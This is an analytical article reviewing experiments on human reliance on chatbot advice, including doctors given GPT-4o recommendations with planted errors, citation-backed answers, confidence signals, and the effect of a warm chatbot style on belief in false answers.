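The best evidence that a simple disclaimer can improve discernment comes from outside health. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared a disclaimer that stayed on the screen with highlighting uncertain words and with removing direct answers. The disclaimer improved appropriate reliance on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, without significantly increasing the time people took. The other two changes only reduced over-reliance. But people can act on a reminder to check an LSAT answer because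 the question contains the information they need, while someone asking whether two medicines are safe together usually needs another source.

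## Doctors trained to check AI advice

Doctors can check a chatbot's health advice better than most people, because they know medicine and are used to consulting reference works. If learning about AI's mistakes helps anyone catch them, it should help doctors. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues tested how doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI responded to errors in ChatGPT's advice.

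### A trial with planted errors

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that ran between June and August 2025. The final version appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, read recommendations from GPT-4o.

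Half of the doctors, chosen at random, saw GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers deliberately added errors to three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

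The main result, usually reported as a fall in "diagnostic accuracy", is based on a score that covers more than the final diagnosis. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration, describes the marking scheme. Doctors earned a point for each plausible diagnosis among their top three, and up to two points for correctly giving the findings that supported or opposed a diagnosis. Their final choice earned one point if it was reasonable and two if it was the best answer. They could also earn up to two points for each of three proposed next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group a doctor was in.

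| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (95% CI −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (95% CI −26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole loss came from the three with planted errors, where the reasoning score must have fallen by about 28 points. On the same assumption, doctors still chose the right top diagnosis in roughly 62% of the cases with planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the doctors who chose correctly probably hadn't caught the error, because they never read the advice.

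### What the fall in scores measures

The result shows that trained doctors can still be misled by bad advice, but every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so it doesn't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have lost 25 points instead of 14, or they might have lost the same. Measuring the course's effect would have required assigning both the training and the errors at random, giving four groups.

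It is also unclear how much of the fall was due to automation bias. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), a summary of a talk, describes the drop as relative to "unassisted physicians", but the comparison group also had ChatGPT's advice, without the planted errors. A doctor who spotted and ignored all three errors would still have lacked the good advice that the other group received on those cases. Some of the 14-point fall may therefore reflect the lack of good advice, and measuring how much would require a third group working without ChatGPT.

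Distrust could also have lowered scores. A doctor who caught an error in one case may have trusted ChatGPT less in the next, where its advice was right. Rejecting good advice and following bad advice would both lower the average score. Separate results for cases with sound and flawed advice would help distinguish the two.

The average loss is also larger than it would be with a more reliable system, because errors were planted in half the cases. If only one recommendation in ten were wrong, the same 28-point loss on each flawed case would lower the average by less than 3 points. But doctors who rarely see errors may check less carefully, so the loss on each flawed case could be greater.

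### How much the same doctors gain from good advice

The team's earlier trial gives a better estimate of how much AI advice helps trained doctors. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors worked through up to six cases after AI training. Those who could use GPT-4o scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources only, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups spent about the same time on each case. This trial had no planted errors, so the gain already accounts for any mistakes GPT-4o made on its own.

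Qazi's talk summary credits this gain to an AI-literacy course, but both groups had taken it, and random assignment decided only who could use GPT-4o. The trial therefore didn't test whether the training helped. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning. Comparing the two trials can't show whether training explains the different results, because the doctors and the model also differed.

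GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Those doctors must have failed to use some good advice, unless the marking scheme rewarded the thorough written reasoning that a language model produces easily. Under-reliance may have lowered trained doctors' scores considerably in the first trial, even though over-reliance is the more obvious concern in the second trial.

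Doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, according to the university (LUMS), so always deferring to the model would not have been ideal either. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's circumstances that the AI seemed to have missed.

### Whether medical experience protects doctors

Knowing about AI and knowing about medicine protect doctors from wrong AI advice in different ways. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

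| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made little difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Discernment should produce this pattern, and here it came from skill at reading mammograms. Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

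Feedback about patients did little to correct doctors' misplaced trust in AI in an experiment reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026). Doctors decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 imaginary patients, whom an AI system had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to it. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors learned each patient's outcome immediately, but the 105 in the analysis still let the labels influence whom they treated, and they generally struggled to learn from the outcomes that the labels were wrong.

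Doctors' stated opinions of the AI's reliability made no significant difference to how strongly the labels affected their treatment decisions. In a follow-up experiment, the drug had no effect, and doctors failed to notice this too. Vinas and colleagues tested a simple classifier and did not train anyone in AI. A chatbot's reasons might give a doctor more to check, or only make a wrong answer more convincing.

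Most of this evidence comes from invented cases, but one trial in live care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. A statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish the two sets, which is evidence against doctors copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, doctors can accept a mistaken suggestion and put it in their own words, and the comparison does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

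### Knowing that errors occur and knowing which answer is wrong

A course can teach doctors that chatbots generally make mistakes, but to reject a particular answer, a doctor needs evidence against it, such as a symptom it leaves out or a test result it doesn't explain.

Suppose a doctor learns in a course that one in ten of a chatbot's recommendations is wrong, but she can't tell which. If she accepts ten recommendations, she will be misled once on average. If she instead rejects three of the ten at random, she will reject an average of 2.7 good recommendations and 0.3 bad ones. She knows how reliable the chatbot is overall, but that doesn't help her choose between its answers.

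In a pilot exercise described in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), medical students attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then worked on a diagnosis with a chatbot. They did not seem to reliably distinguish the chatbot's helpful influence from its harmful one.

Judging by the cases in which doctors outperformed GPT-4o, it might help to teach them to check whether a recommendation has overlooked a warning sign or something unusual about the patient. This would tell doctors where to look, as Chiang and Yin's warning did for users of a simulated AI, but neither Pakistani trial tested whether it works.

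Designers can also attach evidence to each answer. Explanations, an early attempt at this, did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy when the AI's predictions were systematically biased. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians were accurate 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them. Citations and confidence ratings are newer attempts to solve the same problem.

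### Citations that make wrong answers convincing

In Chanda and colleagues' study, 46 physicians from 21 countries used CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers questions and cites passages from these sources. The study included no AI training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions before and after seeing CORA's choice, and judged whether each cited passage supported that choice. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

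The physicians' reliance depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

| | At least one passage seemed to support the answer | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and CORA was wrong | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

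When a citation seemed to support the AI's advice, physicians adopted correct advice far more often, but they also gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 15 of 23 cases. The cited passages could not have established those wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can concern the right disease and drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question. Physicians may take the passage's relevance as proof that the advice is correct.

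Much of the 92% reflected general resistance rather than good judgement, since physicians also turned down 33 of 50 correct answers when no citation seemed supportive. Discernment (the rate of switching to right answers minus the rate of switching to wrong ones) was 26 percentage points without apparent support and 12 points with it. Both figures are low because physicians mostly followed CORA when a citation seemed supportive and mostly ignored it when none did.

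Paying attention to citations was still reasonable. Physicians thought the citations supported CORA's answer in 71% of the cases where CORA could have corrected them and in 48% of those where it could have misled them, so apparent support was a weak clue to accuracy. But they seem to have given it too much weight. In the 75 cases where they saw no support, CORA was right 50 times, while the physicians' final answers were right only 40 times.

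The study can't show that citations caused these results. Physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer plausible may have been more inclined to see support for it. Chanda and colleagues told participants to judge the passages separately from the answer, but they did not assign good and bad citations at random or include a version without citations. The 34.8% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%.

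Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment that makes a causal effect more plausible. In it, citations increased people's stated trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. Chanda and colleagues recommend that systems flag weak search results, show whether a source proves an answer or only matches its subject, and require a check before a doctor changes a diagnosis. Their study did not test these features.

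### Colour-coded confidence

Qazi's team designed another trial to test whether a confidence rating for each case would help trained doctors. The team planned to enroll 50 doctors with at least 10 hours of training in using a language model, according to the Lahore University of Management Sciences registration, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In March 2026, Qazi described the trial as ongoing.

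As before, doctors diagnose six cases in about 75 minutes, and three of ChatGPT's recommendations contain planted errors. This time both groups receive the recommendations with errors. One group reads them as plain text. For the other, the panel also shows ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, followed by a coloured signal for each recommendation.

Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the colour:

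- Red means that average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange means that it is above that figure but below 100%.
- Green means that all three models are 100% confident.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 70%, 80% and 90% average 80%, which is below 85%, so the signal is red. But if the models' confidence is well calibrated, a recommendation rated at 80% is still right four times out of five. A doctor should treat red as a reason to check the advice, because rejecting it automatically would mean rejecting mostly good advice.

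The models' confidence ratings may also be inaccurate. The researchers average three ratings to reduce the effect of any one model's miscalibration, but this helps less when the models make the same mistake, perhaps because they learned from similar medical texts. GPT-5.1 is also closely related to the system whose advice it rates, and may be the same model. The three models may catch a planted error more easily than a mistake ChatGPT makes naturally, because at least one language model has already generated the natural mistake as a plausible answer. The signals could therefore work better in the trial than in a clinic.

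A green signal on a bad recommendation could make a doctor less careful, as an apparently supportive citation did, so a standard safety warning stays on the screen even when the signal is green. A red signal on a good recommendation could keep a patient from getting the right diagnosis, or at least take up more of the doctor's time.

How often this happens depends on how often ChatGPT is wrong. Imagine a signal that turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones:

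| Out of 100 recommendations | 50 are wrong, as in the trial | 10 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red signals on wrong recommendations | 40 | 8 |
| Red signals on right recommendations | 5 | 9 |
| Share of red signals that are justified | 89% | 47% |
| Wrong recommendations without a red signal | 10 | 2 |

The signal is nearly always justified in the trial, but with the more accurate chatbot it would be a false alarm more than half the time. A doctor could still find eight of the ten errors by checking only 17 recommendations. But doctors who get many false alarms may start to ignore the signal.

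The trial tests the statement of general accuracy and the coloured signals together, so a difference between the groups could come from either. From the accuracy statement, doctors learn how often the chatbot is right, as they would in a course, but only the signals help them decide which recommendation to doubt. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need a group that saw the accuracy statement without the colours. They would also need to report how doctors responded to wrong signals, because a doctor who follows the colours has to judge how far to trust the three models that set them.

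## Friendly chatbots and overconfident users

The doctors in the Pakistani trials had learned that chatbots make mistakes, but bad advice still lowered their scores. People may fail to act on what they know about AI for other reasons too. A friendly manner can make a chatbot's answers more believable, and people who overestimate how well they are doing with its help have little reason to check.

### A health assistant that gave false answers

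Two communication researchers, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, tested whether a chatbot's conversational style makes people believe false health information. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment for Penn State, Sundar's university, in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The 477 participants thought they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one prompt from a list and got a false answer, in either a highly conversational style or a plainer one. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

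Participants found the false information more credible when the style was highly conversational, even though they knew they were using an AI. Liao and Sundar think this happened because the style weakened the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines lack human intuition and can't make subjective judgements.

The researchers also showed some people a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, which some could choose to click and the rest had to. A final group had neither the icon nor the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it.

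People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, so checking may not have caused their lower trust. The compulsory button provides better evidence because participants couldn't choose whether to click it. But every answer in the experiment was false, so any fall in trust was an improvement. The experiment can't show whether a conversational style also makes people more likely to believe true answers, or whether people who check a true answer trust it more.

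### Who checks a warm chatbot's answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, and let them look things up. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but some participants saw the chatbot answer "Anopheles mosquito".

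Roughly half the participants used a neutral chatbot. The others used a warm one, which gave the same information but added "Amazing question!", emojis and an offer to explore the subject further. Everyone could send the chatbot more messages, search the web or use another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

The table shows odds ratios calculated from the published coefficients. A ratio of 2 means the odds doubled. For literacy and trust, each ratio compares people one standard deviation apart.

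| | Agreeing with a right answer | Agreeing with a wrong answer | Finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot, compared with neutral | 1.9 (p = .057) | 2.1 (p = .030) | 0.7 (p = .347) |
| Higher chatbot literacy | 0.9 (p = .402) | 0.9 (p = .372) | 1.5 (p = .012) |
| Higher trust in chatbots | 1.7 (p = .005) | 2.0 (p < .001) | 0.7 (p = .028) |

In Yazan and colleagues' study, warmth probably made people agree more with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, whereas a lesson that breeds suspicion makes them agree less in both cases. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the increase was significant only when the chatbot was wrong, but the increase when it was right was almost the same size and fell just short of significance. The difference in manner was fairly small, since people rated the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one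 5.7.

Neither the chatbot's warmth nor the accuracy of its answers had a significant effect on whether people checked them. Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something people already had before the task, but they measured it afterward. Some people may have reported low trust because they had checked and caught the chatbot's mistakes.

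People may also check less than they say. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and only 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 28% of participants visited no other source for any of the six questions. The samples and settings differ, and people may take more care over questions that matter to them than over trivia.

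Literacy did not predict who checked. The researchers measured literacy with another self-rating, asking people how familiar they were with seven terms, including "hallucination", "token" and "transformer". When the chatbot was wrong, people with higher scores were more likely to find the right answer, but not significantly less likely to agree with the chatbot. They may have been better at choosing among the other three options after rejecting the chatbot's answer. Yazan and colleagues similarly suggest that literacy helps people judge what they find when they check.

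### Knowing that a chatbot is a machine

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. 4TU. Ethics and Technology's *I know very well, but all the same…*, a blog post from November 2026, uses this story to argue that AI literacy won't protect people from harmful attachment to chatbots. It accepts that people need to know a chatbot is a mechanism, but holds that the problem often lies in what they want. On this view, a lonely person can know that nobody is listening and still go back to the chatbot to feel heard.

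The argument fits some of the earlier evidence. Risk cards barely changed people's preference for chatbots as emotional company. In the British persuasion experiment, labelling the chatbot as AI did not weaken its influence, but revealing its instructions to persuade did. Knowing what a chatbot has been set up to do may therefore protect people much more than knowing that it is a machine.

The secretary may simply have objected to her employer reading over her shoulder. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary is a person. The argument also applies less well to factual questions. Someone who asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine wants the right dose, and has no obvious desire that a wrong answer would satisfy. Liao and Sundar's results suggest that a chatbot's manner can still mislead people in such cases, but desire isn't needed to explain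 this, since people may just take fluent, personal replies as a sign of competence.

### Teaching habits as well as facts

One reply is that literacy can include habits. A person who always looks up a dose before taking a medicine is protected even if she finds the chatbot charming. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, trust fell with a button that gave people something to do, but not with a warning icon that gave them a fact. The French workshop described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* changed what pupils did without significantly changing their trust.

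The browsing records also suggest that checking is a habit, since most people checked either every question or none. But checking didn't reliably help, as people who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. One reason may be that the researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree, and wrong answers that often came up in search results. A person who stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot could easily have confirmed a mistake.

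People who consulted other AI sources more often were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues recommend this as a strategy. But in their analysis, the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. Something else about people who use several AI tools, such as greater skill at searching, may explain their better results.

A useful checking habit probably has to include a way of judging the results. Someone checking the mosquito answer needs to notice that the question is about a single animal and look for a source that addresses exactly that. Whether lessons can make such habits last is unknown. The French researchers tested their pupils after two days, and the other experiments here lasted one session.

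### Overestimating one's own score

Even people with good habits may not use them if they think they are already doing well. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge their own performance when they use ChatGPT. *Computers in Human Behavior* later published the work as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.

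In the first study, 246 Americans answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test using ChatGPT (GPT-4o). They had to send it at least one prompt per question. Afterwards they estimated how many questions they had got right. The second study paid people for accurate estimates, in case those in the first hadn't put thought into theirs, and added a group that worked without AI.

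| | Average score (out of 20) | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Using ChatGPT did raise scores, but nobody in the first study got more than 16 questions right, so the average estimate was higher than the best score. People were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer from the same person were compared, that person had been more confident in the right one only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

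Much of this may have been misplaced trust in ChatGPT. Participants thought it would get 17.7 questions right on its own, but it actually averaged 13.7. About 59% described relying on it heavily, often by copying in the question and accepting the answer, so estimating their own score was nearly the same as estimating ChatGPT's.

### Whether AI literacy makes people overconfident

Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants in the first study to rate their AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire with three parts. One would hope that people with higher scores judged their performance more accurately. They did not:

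| Part of the literacy questionnaire | Correlation with overestimating one's score | Correlation with actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | .21 | −.06 |
| Critical appraisal | .10 | .06 |
| Practical application | .05 | .06 |

Only the correlation of .21 was statistically significant. People who rated their technical understanding highly gave higher estimates but did not score better. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

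That claim goes further than the results. A correlation of .21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in how much people overestimated their performance, and the other two parts of the questionnaire showed no clear link. All three parts were self-ratings, which barely correlate with tested knowledge. Self-confidence could have led people both to rate their understanding of AI highly and to expect a high score. Participants also rated their literacy after the task, so believing they had done very well may have raised some of their ratings. The finding gives good reason to doubt that feeling literate makes people better judges of their own work, but it doesn't show that learning about AI makes them worse.

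In the second study, the researchers did not give the literacy questionnaire to the group that worked without AI, so it is unknown whether people who claim technical understanding overestimate themselves only when they use ChatGPT or on reasoning tests generally. A comparison with people who worked alone would help, as would replacing the questionnaire with a knowledge test.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the overconfidence

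The second study repeated the main result, but it also gives the best reason to doubt that ChatGPT is to blame for the overestimation. The first study had compared ChatGPT users with an earlier sample of 3,543 people without it, and a statistical model found more overestimation among the users. The second study tested both groups under the same conditions. On simple averages, people without AI overestimated their scores by 3.9 points, slightly more than people who used it.

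ChatGPT may have changed who was overconfident. On tests like this one, weaker performers usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues report that it disappeared in the first study. The weakest group still overestimated by more than the best group (4.5 points against 1.7), but based on their model, the researchers attribute this to a general tendency to guess too high rather than a special lack of insight among weak performers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) objects to the idea that AI strengthens the Dunning–Kruger effect, and describes the problem as a decoupling of performance from self-assessment.

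Some decoupling is almost inevitable when everyone has the same assistant. More than half of the participants in the first study scored 14, 15 or 16, so there was little difference between them to notice. A person who usually does badly at logic puzzles would be right to expect a higher score with ChatGPT, but wouldn't know from experience how much higher.

*Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* reports another experiment suggesting that AI help can distort people's confidence. Participants made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support for memory and judgement, and confidence matched accuracy best among those who had no help. This result is compatible with the equal overestimates in the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, because two groups can be equally overconfident on average while one is worse at knowing which answers to doubt.

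Fernandes suggests that chatbots could ask users to explain their reasoning further, so that users notice what they don't understand. Her team did not test this, and it would make chatbots less convenient to use.

### Confidence labels and sources

Designers might also help people judge answers by showing how confident the model is or where its information came from. Warren and colleagues tested both with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one conversation with a right or wrong answer about snake plant care, a simple physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure medicine. The wrong medical answer recommended starting on 500 mg twice a day, five times the usual dose.

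Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw either a label, speech bubble or percentage showing high or low confidence, or source icons, with or without wording such as "Plant experts agree". Participants rated their trust in the chatbot and their general impression of it, learned whether it had been right, and then rated both again.

At first, people rated right answers as only slightly more accurate than wrong ones (3.78 against 3.63 out of 5). Those who saw some sign of confidence rated high-confidence answers above low-confidence ones by about the same margin (3.77 against 3.62). The type of indicator had a very small effect on trust, with confidence labels and source icons doing slightly better than percentages.

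Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect. That isn't surprising, since someone who knows an answer is wrong doesn't need a confidence label. The gap in trust between right and wrong answers grew from 0.08 to 1.9 standard deviations. This knowledge affected trust far more than the indicators did, but people rarely have it when they need to decide.

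The experiment also can't show whether a good indicator would improve discernment. Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so a person who followed the indicators perfectly would have done no better than chance. Participants also saw a single screenshot, could not open the sources and had no decision to make. Physicians using CORA had real passages to read, but still often took an apparently supportive citation as proof.

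People may need to be taught how to use even an accurate confidence indicator. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A short explanation could correct that mistake, if the developers can say what the number means.

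### What feedback adds to instruction

Feedback tells people how often this chatbot has been wrong on this kind of question and how often they failed to notice, which a general lesson about chatbots' mistakes does not. The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* come close to separating the effects of feedback from those of a general lesson, because students with and without feedback were all told that their adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

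In the first experiment, 123 students discussed four questions with a chatbot and saw the right answer after each conversation. On a fifth question, the chatbot always argued against the student's own answer. It persuaded 95% of students if it had been right all four times and 61% if it had been wrong all four times. Without that feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference, so telling students to think critically was not enough to make them take its record into account.

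But although feedback taught students about the chatbot, they still couldn't tell its good arguments from its bad ones. On the fifth question, it was right about half the time, regardless of its earlier record. Students accepted 76% of its true answers and 82% of its false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. A good record even left students vulnerable to false answers, since a chatbot that had always been right before persuaded 96% of them when it argued for one.

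People can also conclude too much from a little feedback. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, trust among those who had seen a sign of confidence rose by about 0.5 points out of 5 after one right answer and fell by 1.4 after one wrong one. A single mistake is weak evidence of how a chatbot will do on other subjects. The experiment with doctors and imaginary patients showed that feedback is even harder to learn from when it depends partly on luck.

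Outside an experiment, people can get clear feedback by asking a chatbot about a subject they know well. A gardener who sees it wrongly recommend daily watering for a snake plant learns that it can make basic mistakes about plant care, which a general warning wouldn't tell her. But a chatbot that is right about common houseplants may still invent facts about a rare one, so correct answers to questions she can check could make her too trusting on those she can't.
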